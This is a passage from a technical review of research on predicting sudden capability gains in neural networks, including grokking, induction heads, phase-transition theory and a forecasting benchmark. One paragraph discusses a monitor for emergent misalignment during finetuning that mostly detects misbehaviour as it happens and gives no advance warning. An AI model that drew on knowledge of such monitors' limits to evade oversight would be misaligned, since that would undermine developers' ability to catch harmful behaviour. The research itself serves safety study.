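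On the Dyck task, the timing of the alarm also failed to predict when networks would grok. At a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm came at step 200 in all three runs, about the earliest a rule based on the first three measurements can trigger, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the run with the earliest alarm was the last to grok. At most, the alarm indicates that a network has entered a stage from which it may generalise.

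### Pushing the defect up and down

Xu also intervened in training to test whether the defect plays a causal role. Two interventions were meant to raise the defect, one with a single large push to the weights and the other with repeated small amounts of noise. The other two were meant to lower it by removing or penalising the part of each gradient outside the few directions in which the weights had mainly moved in an earlier run.

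| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large push | No effect | Did not grok | About 50% faster |
| Repeated noise | No effect | About 32% faster | About 40% faster |
| Removing outside directions | Prevented grokking | About 2.3 times slower | About 50% slower |
| Penalising outside directions | Prevented grokking | Did not grok | Delayed |

Lowering the defect delayed or prevented grokking on every task, and Xu concludes that grokking requires the geometry that the defect measures. But blocking most directions of movement could slow almost any kind of learning, whether or not the defect matters. The speed-up from noise also has another possible explanation, since Power and colleagues had already found that some noise during training helps networks generalise.

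The percentages are weaker evidence than the complete failures to grok. For SCAN, Xu uses the fastest untreated run, which took about 9,500 steps, as the baseline. The noisy run took 8,500 steps, about 11% fewer, and the run without outside directions took 28,500, three times as many. The published percentages don't match these figures and would fit a baseline of about 12,500 steps. Untreated runs took 9,500 to 17,500 steps in this experiment but 6,500 to 7,200 in the main SCAN table at the same learning rate, a larger difference than the effect of the noise. For Dyck, the slowed run took 4,500 steps, which is within the range of 2,900 to 7,500 for untreated runs with different seeds.

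### Runs that never generalise

A signal that appears before every case of grokking is useful only if it is absent from at least some runs that never grok. Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay. However, that count shows only that none of the six runs grokked, not whether the signal appeared in any of them.

In earlier work on modular arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained networks on six operations, two of which never generalised. The defect still grew 30- to 50-fold in the networks that failed, well above the tenfold rise that the alarm rule requires. It would also have passed the rule's floor of 20, but only if it started above about 0.7 for a 30-fold rise or 0.4 for a 50-fold rise. A higher threshold would not cleanly separate failures from successes, because the defect grew 10- to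 1,000-fold in the successful networks. Xu therefore calls the rise necessary but not sufficient for grokking. The SCAN run that grokked without an alarm is an exception to the claim that the rise is necessary, at least with this alarm rule.

Some networks trained on the two unsuccessful operations may also have learned part of the rule, since their test accuracies reached up to 78%. A rise in the defect in those networks would therefore not be entirely a false alarm. Networks that only memorise would make a cleaner comparison.

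Other candidate signals did not transfer between tasks. In modular arithmetic and Dyck, the movement of the weights became less concentrated in a single direction before grokking, but in SCAN it was still becoming more concentrated when the network generalised. The two largest components of the attention weights separated before grokking in modular arithmetic and after it in the other two tasks. The defect is the most consistent of these signals, but measuring its false-alarm rate would require many runs that grok and many that do not. In the SCAN and Dyck sweeps, 27 of 29 runs grokked, so a forecaster who predicted grokking every time would have been right in 93% of them. Xu's tables of alarms omit the two runs that failed.

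## How transformers abruptly learn to copy

Grokking occurs in small networks that train repeatedly on the same few examples. Large language models train on most of their text only once, but they also change abruptly early in training, when they learn to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. Researchers understand the mechanism behind this ability, the induction circuit, well enough to trace it by hand. This makes it a good case for studying what determines when a sudden gain happens and whether anything changes beforehand.

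### Two heads that complete a pattern

The induction circuit uses two attention heads in different layers to predict the next token. For example, given the text "Mrs Dursley thanked Mrs", with each word treated as one token, it predicts "Dursley".

The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each position to the preceding token and adds information about that token to what is stored at that position.

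| Position | Token | Record added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | None |
| 2 | Dursley | Comes after "Mrs" |
| 3 | thanked | Comes after "Dursley" |
| 4 | Mrs | Comes after "thanked" |

At position 4, where the current token is "Mrs", the induction head in the later layer then searches for a position with the record "comes after Mrs". It finds position 2 and copies the token from that position, which makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next.

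Without these records, the induction head could find the earlier "Mrs" but not the token that followed it. A standard transformer therefore needs at least two layers to form the circuit. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never appeared together in training, so researchers test for it with a string of random tokens repeated once. During the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. Its prefix-matching score is the average share of attention it gives to that token.

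### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much each one benefited from context. Their score is how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This difference was less than 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of the loss) at first, then rose to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Models of very different sizes reached the same level, but one-layer models never did.

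Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models came 1% to 2% of the way through training. Loss also fell faster there, which shows as a small bump in the loss curve. Some predictions got worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows the first two instances of "Mrs", and the models gave the first "Mrs Potter" a lower probability after the change than before it. An induction head would make this mistake, since it would predict "Dursley" again.

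Olsson and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the coincidence in time. The models may have learned at that point to combine layers in general, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms together. To test the link, they changed the architecture so that each head could combine information about a token and the one before it, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. One-layer models then learned to use context, and deeper models learned it earlier than usual. The team also removed heads from small trained models. In those made only of attention layers, almost all of the benefit from context came from induction heads. They did not remove heads from their largest models, so the evidence there is only correlational.

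*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in two-layer transformers that label an item using examples in the context. The loss fell suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed in the second layer. After that, cutting the direct path from first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, although those heads had helped earlier in training.

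Induction heads may not account for everything people call in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt later found that a different set of heads accounts for most of a model's performance when a prompt contains several solved examples of a task. Olsson and colleagues measured how much context helps on average in ordinary text, so both findings can be right.

The bump gives no useful lead time, because it appears during the gain. A narrow window and a bump don't establish a phase transition in the strict sense, although Olsson and colleagues call the event a "phase change" and compare it to melting ice.

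### A theory of the previous-token head

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derived a phase transition for the first half of the circuit, which they call a copy head. Their network has one attention layer and receives sequences of 25 random tokens from a vocabulary of five. At each position, it has to output the previous token. The control parameter is P, the number of training sequences.

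The theory reduces all possible attention patterns to mixtures of uniform attention, where every position attends equally to all 25 tokens, and copy attention, where each position attends only to the previous token. Each pattern has an order parameter that measures its strength. Standard transformers use softmax attention, which exponentiates the attention scores and scales the results to add up to 1. More copy attention then means less uniform attention, so a single order parameter is enough. An equivalent measure is A, the share of attention on the previous token, which is 4% under uniform attention and 100% under copy attention.

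For each P, Lavie and colleagues calculated an effective landscape, in which the lowest point is the most probable attention pattern given the training data. Two terms compete in it. One rewards patterns that fit the data and grows with P. The other penalises large attention scores, which require large weights. If the previous token's score exceeds those of the other 24 tokens by s, then

A = e^s / (e^s + 24)

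and the penalty is proportional to s².

| Score advantage s | Attention on the previous token | Penalty, relative to s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 24% | 4 |
| 3 | 46% | 9 |
| 4 | 69% | 16 |
| 5 | 86% | 25 |

The first unit of s adds only 6 percentage points of attention, while the third adds 22. A small step towards copying therefore achieves little, which helps explain why the landscape can have two valleys, one near uniform attention and one at strong copying. The copying valley deepens as the number of sequences, P, grows. The two valleys are equally deep at about 300 sequences, and beyond that the copying valley is deeper. The best value of the order parameter therefore jumps from one valley to the other, which makes this a first-order transition.

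Lavie and colleagues then trained ten networks at each of 14 values of P. The loss dropped sharply near 300 sequences, and the threshold moved when they changed the sequence length and vocabulary size, both as predicted. For long sequences, the predicted threshold grows as L(ln L)², where L is the sequence length, so going from 25 to 50 tokens roughly triples the data needed.

The same task has a different transition under linear attention, a simplified version without the exponentials. In the theory, the model goes from ignoring the context to attending uniformly through a second-order transition at about 23 sequences. Copying then takes over at around 320 sequences in a crossover, a change that is fast but stays smooth even in an infinitely large system.

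The theory comes closer to the strict definition of a phase transition than most accounts of sudden learning, because it has an explicit large-system limit in which the jump becomes perfectly sharp and it predicts where the jump occurs. But it covers only one attention head in one very wide layer, with random tokens and the correct answer supplied at every position. Lavie and colleagues propose studying a two-layer transformer next, partly because the second layer might change the type of transition.

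### Does the jump come without warning?

Lavie and colleagues conclude that the softmax transition has no precursor, which makes the onset of copying "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". Under linear attention, however, fluctuations grow before the first transition. If the conclusion holds for real language models, most of which use softmax attention, it limits what monitoring can achieve.

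The conclusion applies to a series of finished networks, each trained on a different amount of data. Someone who had trained networks on 100, 200 and 250 sequences would have found nearly uniform attention every time and no sign that 300 would be different. Even so, "unpredictable" is too strong, because researchers can use the theory to predict the threshold from the length of the sequences, the vocabulary and a few training settings. In a first-order transition, the copying valley also exists slightly before it becomes the lowest. A researcher could test for it by starting a network with the copying pattern already in place and checking whether training preserves it. The appendix to *Phase Transitions in Attention* makes a weaker and more defensible claim, that the order parameter itself need not change smoothly before the transition.

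The conclusion also has very little bearing on signals during a single training run. The landscape shows which attention pattern is best for a given amount of data, but not whether an optimiser reaches it. As in the two-layer theory of grokking, the landscape stays fixed during a run, so a network that trains on 800 sequences is past the threshold from its first step. Training also doesn't simply descend this landscape, because the optimiser adjusts weights rather than attention patterns. Some of the networks with linear attention got stuck in the worse of two valleys, and Lavie and colleagues left those runs out of the comparison with the theory. All the softmax networks reached the best valley. Finding out how gradually they got there requires experiments that follow attention through training.

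### What changes while the loss is flat

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers modulo 17. Given 5, 14 and 9, it should output 5, then 2 (from 5 + 14 = 19), then 6 (from 14 + 9 = 23). Every training step used new examples. The loss stayed almost flat for a long time and then dropped.

Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on the correct inputs. It rose smoothly from near 0 to near 0.8, and much of the rise came before the loss dropped. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely changed while the share increased notably. Like the progress measures that Nanda and colleagues built for grokking, this one requires researchers to know the solution in advance. That is less of a problem for copying, because they already know which token a previous-token head should attend to.

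Two of their other measurements don't require this knowledge. In the first 50 steps, the network began to repeat itself, until about 80% of its outputs matched the output that followed. Its internal representations of different positions also became almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means identical directions. Both measures fell as attention improved, while the loss was still nearly flat. Gopalani and Hu found the same repetition and near-parallel representations early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models. An alarm based on a fall in repetition would still need testing on runs in which the loss never drops.

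They also showed that attention controls the length of the plateau. The plateau was shorter when they multiplied the attention on the correct inputs by ten, and longer when they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2. It disappeared when they gave a new network the attention weights and embeddings from a finished run. Giving the network only the embeddings, or only the layers that process information after attention, made little difference.

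These results count only partly against the claim that change comes without warning in softmax attention. The main experiments used linear attention, where Lavie and colleagues also expect gradual change. However, Gopalani and Hu report similar results with softmax in an appendix.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, offer a less encouraging example with softmax. They trained a one-layer transformer to output 16 bits, each recording whether an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. The loss dropped suddenly each time the network learned one of the output bits. In the drop they examined closely, two heads still had roughly uniform attention at step 2,500 but showed the right pattern by step 3,000. Their attention narrowed as the loss fell, so it gave little or no advance warning.

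The number of possible patterns helps explain the difficulty. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. With eight bits, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues raised the attention scores of the correct bits, it solved the task in under 1,000 steps.

Experiments with cellular automata gave a similar result. A four-layer transformer had to work out which of 256 rules had produced a sequence of rows and then continue the sequence. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. Longer rows made the fall more abrupt, and with rows of 512 cells the network learned nothing in 10,000 steps. Directing its attention to the three relevant cells of the previous row cut the plateau before the loss fell to about 100 steps, regardless of row length. The number of rules had little effect on the plateau except where the task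 became too hard to learn. The abruptness in this task came from the search for the relevant cells, much more than from the complexity of the rule.

### Calculating when induction heads form

A developer can estimate when induction heads will form in a language model without monitoring the run at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with various batch sizes B (the number of texts per step) and context sizes C (the number of tokens per text). They dated the formation of induction heads to the first bend in the curve of the best head's prefix-matching score. The number of steps to that point is approximately

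U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The number of tokens is U × B × C. The formula gives:

| Batch size | Context size | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 16 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

The last row uses roughly Pythia's settings. With larger batches, the heads form after fewer steps but more tokens. Increasing the batch from 16 to 512 texts cuts the number of steps to about a quarter but uses nine times as much data.

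In models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, size had no significant effect on when induction heads formed. This is strong evidence that induction heads do not require a large model, and so are not an emergent ability in that sense.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986, but this somewhat overstates how well the formula works. Both numbers are step counts multiplied by the same batch and context sizes, so they would correlate even if the formula predicted the steps poorly. The correlation was also measured on the same runs used to fit the coefficients. A better test would be to predict the formation step for new settings before training. Timing varied little across three seeds in each of six configurations, but after the first 100 million tokens the checkpoints were 100 million tokens apart, which is too far apart to show small differences.

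The formula assumes that induction heads will form, which depends on the text. They never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, or when Aoyama and colleagues selected the training text so that only 30% of the passages contained a repeated bigram (a pair of neighbouring tokens). Above that level, more repetition made the heads develop faster and end up stronger, but did not significantly change when they started to form. In further experiments with artificial text, whether the heads formed depended largely on how often bigrams recurred and how reliably the first token of a recurring pair predicted the second. Both properties can be measured in a dataset before training.

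### Random arrival across seeds

It is much harder to predict when abilities that depend on copying will appear. Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. They gave each model a fixed prompt and looked for the first checkpoint at which its most likely next token was correct. In one task, the prompt contains a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which the model must supply.

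The ability appeared at widely different points in training, even among models that differed only in their seed. In some of the smaller models, it did not appear within the 143,000 steps. All ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that training each attention head amounts to an independent search for useful patterns, so a model with more heads is likely to find one sooner. In their artificial tasks, adding heads sped up learning.

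When an ability arrives at random, it is even easier to mistake a difference in timing for a threshold in model size. Suppose the ability has a constant chance of arriving at each training step, with an average wait of 150,000 steps in a small model and 30,000 in a large one. By step 143,000, 61% of the small model's runs would have the ability, compared with 99% of the large model's. A developer who trained one model of each size could easily see the small one fail and the large one succeed.

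If the chance of learning to copy were constant throughout the plateau, no measurement could give advance warning. But a wide spread in when runs learn to copy does not prove that the chance is constant, because hidden progress could also advance at a different speed in each run. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the relevant attention patterns throughout the plateau, in both successful and failed runs.

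Baherwani and colleagues' results look inconsistent with the regular timing that Aoyama and colleagues found because the two studies measure different things. Aoyama and colleagues use a prefix-matching score, which measures how one attention head attends to repeated random tokens, whereas Baherwani and colleagues test whether a model answers a specific prompt correctly. Even small models learned their simplest task, completing a word that appeared earlier in the prompt, early in training. Other prompts need several heads to work together, and the same ability can appear at different times for different prompts of the same kind. It therefore seems possible to predict when the basic circuit will form, but not when a model will gain a particular skill that uses it.

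Baherwani and colleagues investigated what a model lacked just before it gained a skill by inserting attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it. They tested each head separately, then combined the patterns from the 16 heads with the largest effect. With these patterns inserted, the earlier checkpoint gave the correct token most of the probability it would later have. For the repeated string, the important heads included a previous-token head and a copying head, and the model needed both.

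The experiment shows that the rest of the network could use the right attention patterns before the model learned to produce them. But consecutive checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much earlier the rest was ready. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes the recovery look better than it would with heads chosen in advance. In the largest model, the sets of important heads for different repetition prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% expected by chance.

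This method can't give advance warning, because the inserted patterns come from a later checkpoint. Changing the training data may be a more practical way to influence when the ability appears. In four seeds of a 160-million-parameter model, training briefly on cellular automata or strings of brackets before any ordinary text made the simple word-completion ability appear earlier, but had no consistent effect on a task of continuing numbered lists.

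## A test that scored warnings as forecasts

An induction head can't work until a previous-token head has recorded, at each position, which token came before. Someone who sees the previous-token head form during training might therefore be able to predict when copying will arrive. In 2026, Howe built a benchmark to test this warning and several for grokking. It scores each warning by its lead time, how often the event falls inside the forecast interval, and how often the warning is triggered in runs where the ability never arrives.

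The benchmark has a single author and covers only small models. Most of its runs are grokking experiments. The language experiments use two-layer transformers trained on artificial languages, and the public language models in the benchmark have at most a billion parameters. Before running the experiments, Howe recorded the predictions and the results that would refute them, but in the project's own public repository rather than an outside registry. Nobody else appears to have reviewed or replicated the results, although a replication should need only one consumer graphics card, which is what Howe used.

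Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) had already reported lead times and false alarms together in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, so Howe's claim that earlier work never scored warning signals as forecasts is slightly unfair to them. They trained small transformers on modular addition and tracked the probabilities that each network gave to the correct answers on 100 training examples. In each short window of training, they fitted a linear model to the changes in these probabilities and measured its error. Their main alarm fires when this error is more than ten times the run's own baseline in two successive windows. They tested it on five runs that grokked and 12 that did not.

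| Misfit needed for an alarm | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

A lead of 1,068 steps is long for networks that typically grok at around step 3,400, but six of the ten alarms under the main rule were false. Wang and colleagues also report an AUROC of about 0.93, where 1 is perfect separation of the two groups and 0.5 is chance. This looks much better than any row of the table. On runs with four other seeds, the main rule caught no grokking runs and gave no false alarms.

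### Alarms for grokking

Howe's grokking data come from 466 runs and draw on an earlier experiment designed to produce both successes and failures. In that experiment, reported in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), Howe trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 97. In some runs, a second loss pulled together the network's internal representations of chosen training examples. Howe varied which examples this loss grouped together and gave each run 50,000 passes through the training data.

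| Training | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 |
| Examples with the same sum pulled together | 22 of 30 |
| Examples with the same difference pulled together | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups pulled together | 0 of 20 |
| Ordinary, with weight size copied from the same-sum runs | 0 of 15 |

Grouping by difference is wrong for an addition task, but it requires the same periodic features as grouping by sum, which is probably why those networks still generalised. A network can fit random groups only by memorising them.

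The last row of the table shows how easily an intervention can make a monitor give false alarms. The extra loss raised the total size of the weights from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Howe then forced networks in ordinary training to follow exactly the same path of weight sizes, and none of them generalised. A monitor trained to treat this path as a sign that networks were about to generalise would have given a false alarm in all 15 runs.

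One measure, the clustering of test examples with the same answer in the network's representations, did better within this training recipe. The clustering began during the plateau, before test accuracy jumped. Howe reports that it preceded and predicted generalisation in all 95 runs. But 44 of those runs never generalised, so for them the claim can only mean that the clustering failed to form. The measure also requires the correct answers to the test examples.

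The later benchmark set a stricter standard, and the alarms for grokking mostly failed it. Howe wanted a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, and no alarm achieved this on the arithmetic tasks. Some runs that failed to generalise gave a stronger signal than runs that succeeded, so any threshold high enough to exclude those failures also excluded real cases. Thresholds fitted in one domain also did not work in another, because signal size depended on the training conditions. An indicator that needed no labels would have been more practical, but it failed its confirmation test. It had been responding to Howe's interventions rather than to approaching generalisation.

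According to Howe's summary, the timing of grokking can be forecast in individual runs. Given these failures, that can be true only within one training recipe and with a loose limit on false alarms.

Howe also found that the 5% limit on false alarms can be meaningless when there are too few failed runs. With only one failed run, the measured false-alarm rate is either 0% or 100%, so an alarm meets the limit if it doesn't go off in that run. Howe therefore required a minimum number of failed runs for fitting a threshold.

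### Thirty runs that differ only by seed

For the language experiments, Howe trained 30 transformers with identical settings but different random seeds. The formation-time equation of Aoyama and colleagues depends only on batch size and context size, so it gives the same step for all 30 and can't predict which will learn to copy first. Howe recorded when each transformer's previous-token head and induction head formed.

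The alarm and event times had a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 means that the alarms came in the same order across runs as the events. The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of training. The most favourable version of an alarm based on a loss threshold ranked the runs equally well but led by only 50 steps.

Rank correlation misses this difference because it depends only on the order of the runs. Three invented runs make the problem visible:

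| Run | Copying arrives | Late alarm | Early alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 5,950 | 5,050 |
| B | 6,400 | 6,350 | 5,400 |
| C | 7,000 | 6,950 | 5,900 |

Both alarms have a rank correlation of 1 with the event, but the late one leaves 50 steps to react and the early one about 1,000. An alarm that fired at the event, or 500 steps afterwards, would also score 1. Howe had registered rank correlation as a measure of success and later concluded that it gives high scores to alarms that merely detect an event under way.

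Other monitors also often detect a change without giving advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in a much wider range of situations. In the 24 runs where both the monitor's estimate and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour crossed 6%, the alarm was early in four, simultaneous in 16 and late in four, so the median lead was zero. Such a monitor could still help a developer stop a run promptly, but it does not forecast misalignment.

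Howe also gave each alarm a forecast interval using conformal prediction. This method measures the gap between alarm and event in each of a set of calibration runs, then uses the spread of those gaps as the interval for new runs. For example, if 19 calibration runs and one new run are all random draws from the same population, the new gap has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the 19. Howe's intervals contained the event in all 15 held-out runs.

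The coverage would be more impressive if the runs had differed more, but the spread of formation times across seeds only just cleared the minimum that Howe had registered. When all runs learn to copy at nearly the same step, a forecaster who ignores the alarm and predicts the average step will often be right too. The high rank correlation shows that the alarm contains some information about individual runs, but its intervals should be compared with a forecast based on the average step.

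### Runs in which the ability cannot form

Failed runs in a grokking experiment are ambiguous, because a network that has not generalised after 50,000 passes might do so later. Howe avoided this in the language experiments by building blocked runs, in which the ability cannot form, so any alarm must be false. One way to block the ability is to train on data without the patterns that make copying useful. Another is to restrict the architecture, for instance to a single layer, which rules out the standard induction circuit.

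But blocking can make the test too easy. If the training data contain nothing useful to learn, training doesn't favor a previous-token head either, and the alarm stays silent only because no such head forms. Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which the previous token helps predict the next one, whether or not the network can copy. In all ten blocked runs with this language, the previous-token head formed and the simple alarm fired falsely.

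The previous-token head is therefore necessary for the usual circuit, but its presence doesn't reliably indicate that the rest will follow. Howe proposes a combined alarm that fires only if the head has formed and the network's behaviour shows partial signs of copying at the same evaluation. It never fired in the blocked runs of either language. In the trap language, it also ranked the successful runs perfectly by when copying arrived. Howe presents the alarm as a repair prompted by the trap runs, so its perfect results on those runs are weaker evidence than its results on later runs.

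In total, the combined alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. That does not make the false-alarm rate zero. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a similar problem, the claim that a model lacks an ability, as a statistical test on a limited number of trials. The same reasoning applies to silent alarms. If the true false-alarm rate is q and the runs are independent, the chance of no false alarms in 33 runs is (1 − q)³³. This falls to 5% at

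q = 1 − 0.05^(1/33) ≈ 0.087

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. Suppose again that one run in ten gains the ability, and that the alarm catches every case. At a false-alarm rate of 8.7%, 1,000 runs would produce 100 correct alarms and 78 false ones. Bringing the upper limit down to 1% would take about 300 blocked runs without a false alarm. The calculation also applies only to the kinds of blocked run that Howe built, and the trap language showed that a new kind can make a large difference.

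### Blind tests and a rule of proportion

A forecast interval calibrated on one set of runs is not guaranteed to hold under other training settings. To test whether the intervals would hold, Howe fixed the rule, published it and only then trained networks with settings not used in the calibration. The interval contained the event in 10 of 10 runs in the first blind test and in 9 of 10 in the second.

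These two tests assumed a fixed gap of about 975 steps between the alarm and the event. Howe then looked for what determines the gap. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size, 2.35 times. Either change would stretch 975 steps to roughly 2,200 or 2,300, so a forecast based on the fixed gap would have placed the event more than 1,200 steps too early. The fixed gap had worked in the first two blind tests because the new settings happened to leave the overall pace of learning about the same.

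What stayed nearly constant was the alarm's position relative to the event. In 80 runs covering both languages and all the settings, the alarm fired at a median of 84.3% of the time from the start of training to the arrival of copying. The full range was 73.9% to 89.8%. Dividing 1 by these shares turns them into a forecast:

- central estimate: 1.19 × the step of the alarm
- interval: 1.11 to 1.36 × the step of the alarm

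An alarm at step 5,000 therefore forecasts arrival between steps 5,550 and 6,800, with a central estimate of step 5,950. If the interval holds, the developer would have at least 550 steps to react. The interval is wide by design, because its limits are close to the most extreme values seen in the 80 runs (1/0.898 is 1.11 and 1/0.739 is 1.35).

Howe fixed the new interval before a third blind test, at another unfamiliar learning rate. Copying arrived inside the interval in all five runs, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the step of the alarm, and fresh blocked runs produced no false alarms. The small numbers leave room for much lower coverage than the scores suggest:

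| Test | Events inside the interval | Lowest true coverage compatible with this, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds, same settings | 15 of 15 | 82% |
| First blind test | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| Second blind test | 9 of 10 | 61% |
| Third blind test, proportional rule | 5 of 5 | 55% |

The proportional rule rests on better evidence than Xu's similar-looking power law for the lead time of the commutator defect. Xu's alarm on the SCAN task came early in training however late the network grokked. Howe's alarm comes later when copying comes later, even among runs that differ only in their seed, so its timing contains information about the event.

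Nobody knows why the alarm fires about five-sixths of the way to the event. Howe suggests that different structures in the network compete for the training signal, so anything that slows the induction head lengthens the gap proportionally. This is untested, and the fraction may differ for other abilities or architectures.

### Public language models

Howe also examined checkpoints from three public families of language models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2, and reports that the previous-token head formed before copying appeared in all of them. In an OLMo-2 checkpoint at one billion training tokens, the head had formed but copying was still absent. But both parts of Howe's registered prediction for Pythia were wrong. The head formed earlier than expected, and the loss was a better predictor.

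These checkpoints can provide evidence for the order of events, but they barely test the proportional rule. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the smaller Pythia models to ten seeds each, but the saved checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 1,000 and then come every 1,000 steps. The paper reports that answers stop being random at around step 1,000. If copying arrived exactly then, the rule would put the alarm at about step 843, where no checkpoint exists, so the head and the ability would first appear in the same checkpoint.

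The gap in OLMo is larger. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports that previous-token and induction heads form within roughly the first 2% of training in three models of about a billion active parameters. OLMo's first public checkpoint comes only after 2 billion tokens, and the first for its relative OLMoE comes after 20 billion. Xu also found that the induction heads present at formation overlapped by only about a third with those in the finished model. A monitor should therefore check every head at each checkpoint, because tracking only the heads that matter at the end could miss the ones that formed first.

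A 15% lead would also be shorter in practice than it sounds. In Howe's small networks, copying arrived late enough that a lead of 975 steps was a sizeable part of the run. In the Pythia example, the same rule gives a lead of 157 steps out of 143,000, or about 0.1% of training.

### Obstacles at the frontier

Howe does not claim the method is ready for the largest models. The most serious obstacle is that nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that developers worry about. Researchers had already traced the induction circuit by hand before Howe used half of it as a warning. For an ability such as finding security flaws in software, someone would first have to discover which internal structures precede it, and networks may develop the ability in many ways. The trap language suggests that even a correct precursor needs a second measurement, because a network may build the same structure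 for another purpose.

Calibration also requires many training runs. Howe could train 30 copies of a network to learn how much the gap varies, but a frontier developer normally trains each large model once. A developer could instead calibrate the alarm on many small models and apply it to the large one. But that would change the model's size and probably the training settings, and the thresholds for grokking failed under that kind of change. The proportional rule still worked for one ability when the learning rate and batch size changed, but Howe recommends repeating the calibration after any change that could alter the pace of learning.

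It can also be hard to date when an ability appears. Howe at first counted an ability as present once its score passed half of its maximum in that run, but a single unusually high score could shift the date, so Howe switched to fixed thresholds. Abilities can also disappear, as copying did late in the training of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, so an alarm may correctly predict an ability that the finished model lacks.

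Blocked runs are probably the easiest part of the method to transfer. A developer could train smaller models on data that lacks what a given ability requires, keep everything else as close as possible to the main run, and count how often a proposed alarm fires. Howe considers a library of such runs the most useful next step. Some of them would have to be traps, in which the precursor is useful for something other than that ability.

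## Fluctuations and geometry measured in other training runs

Howe's alarm for copying depends on a known precursor, but most abilities have no known precursor. A general sign, of the kind physics predicts near many thresholds, would therefore be more useful. Researchers have looked for such signs in image classifiers, small language models and models that learn by trial and error. Most of the signs they found appear at the same time as the change, and few of the studies include runs in which nothing changed.

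### Image classifiers near the edge of chaos

If each layer of a deep network multiplies the activity by a factor σ, called the branching parameter, then after 100 layers the activity is about 0.00003 times its original size for σ = 0.9 and about 14,000 times for σ = 1.1. The network is critical at σ = 1, where activity neither dies out nor explodes. The Lyapunov exponent is a related measure of how fast a small difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer. It is negative if differences die out, positive if they spread, and zero at the critical point. Packard's spreading rate for cellular automata was much the same measure, with time steps in place of layers.

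Vock and Meisel (*Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, 2025) measured how far 80 trained image classifiers were from the critical point. All 80 were on the chaotic side, and those closer to the critical point were more accurate. Measures of criticality alone accounted for 32% to 50% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7% to 20% for measures of size. Newer classifiers tended to be closer to the critical point, so the correlation could partly reflect other improvements made over the same decade. But most architectures also moved closer to the critical point when developers retrained them with a better training recipe, which raised accuracy by a median of 2.8%.

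Vock and Meisel found more direct evidence in networks trained to classify handwritten digits. They added a penalty to the loss that grows with the square of the difference between the network's Lyapunov exponent and a target value. Under the ordinary loss, networks stayed chaotic for all four kinds of starting weights. With the penalty, their exponent stayed near zero and they classified digits more accurately.

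This transition separates two ways a network with fixed weights can pass on signals. In networks of 1,000 layers, Vock and Meisel found that the critical strength of the connections fell about tenfold as the layers widened from 25 to 1,600 neurons. Most of that drop may occur simply because a neuron in a wider layer adds up more inputs. If the weights have random signs, the sum grows with the square root of the width, which alone would lower the critical strength eightfold.

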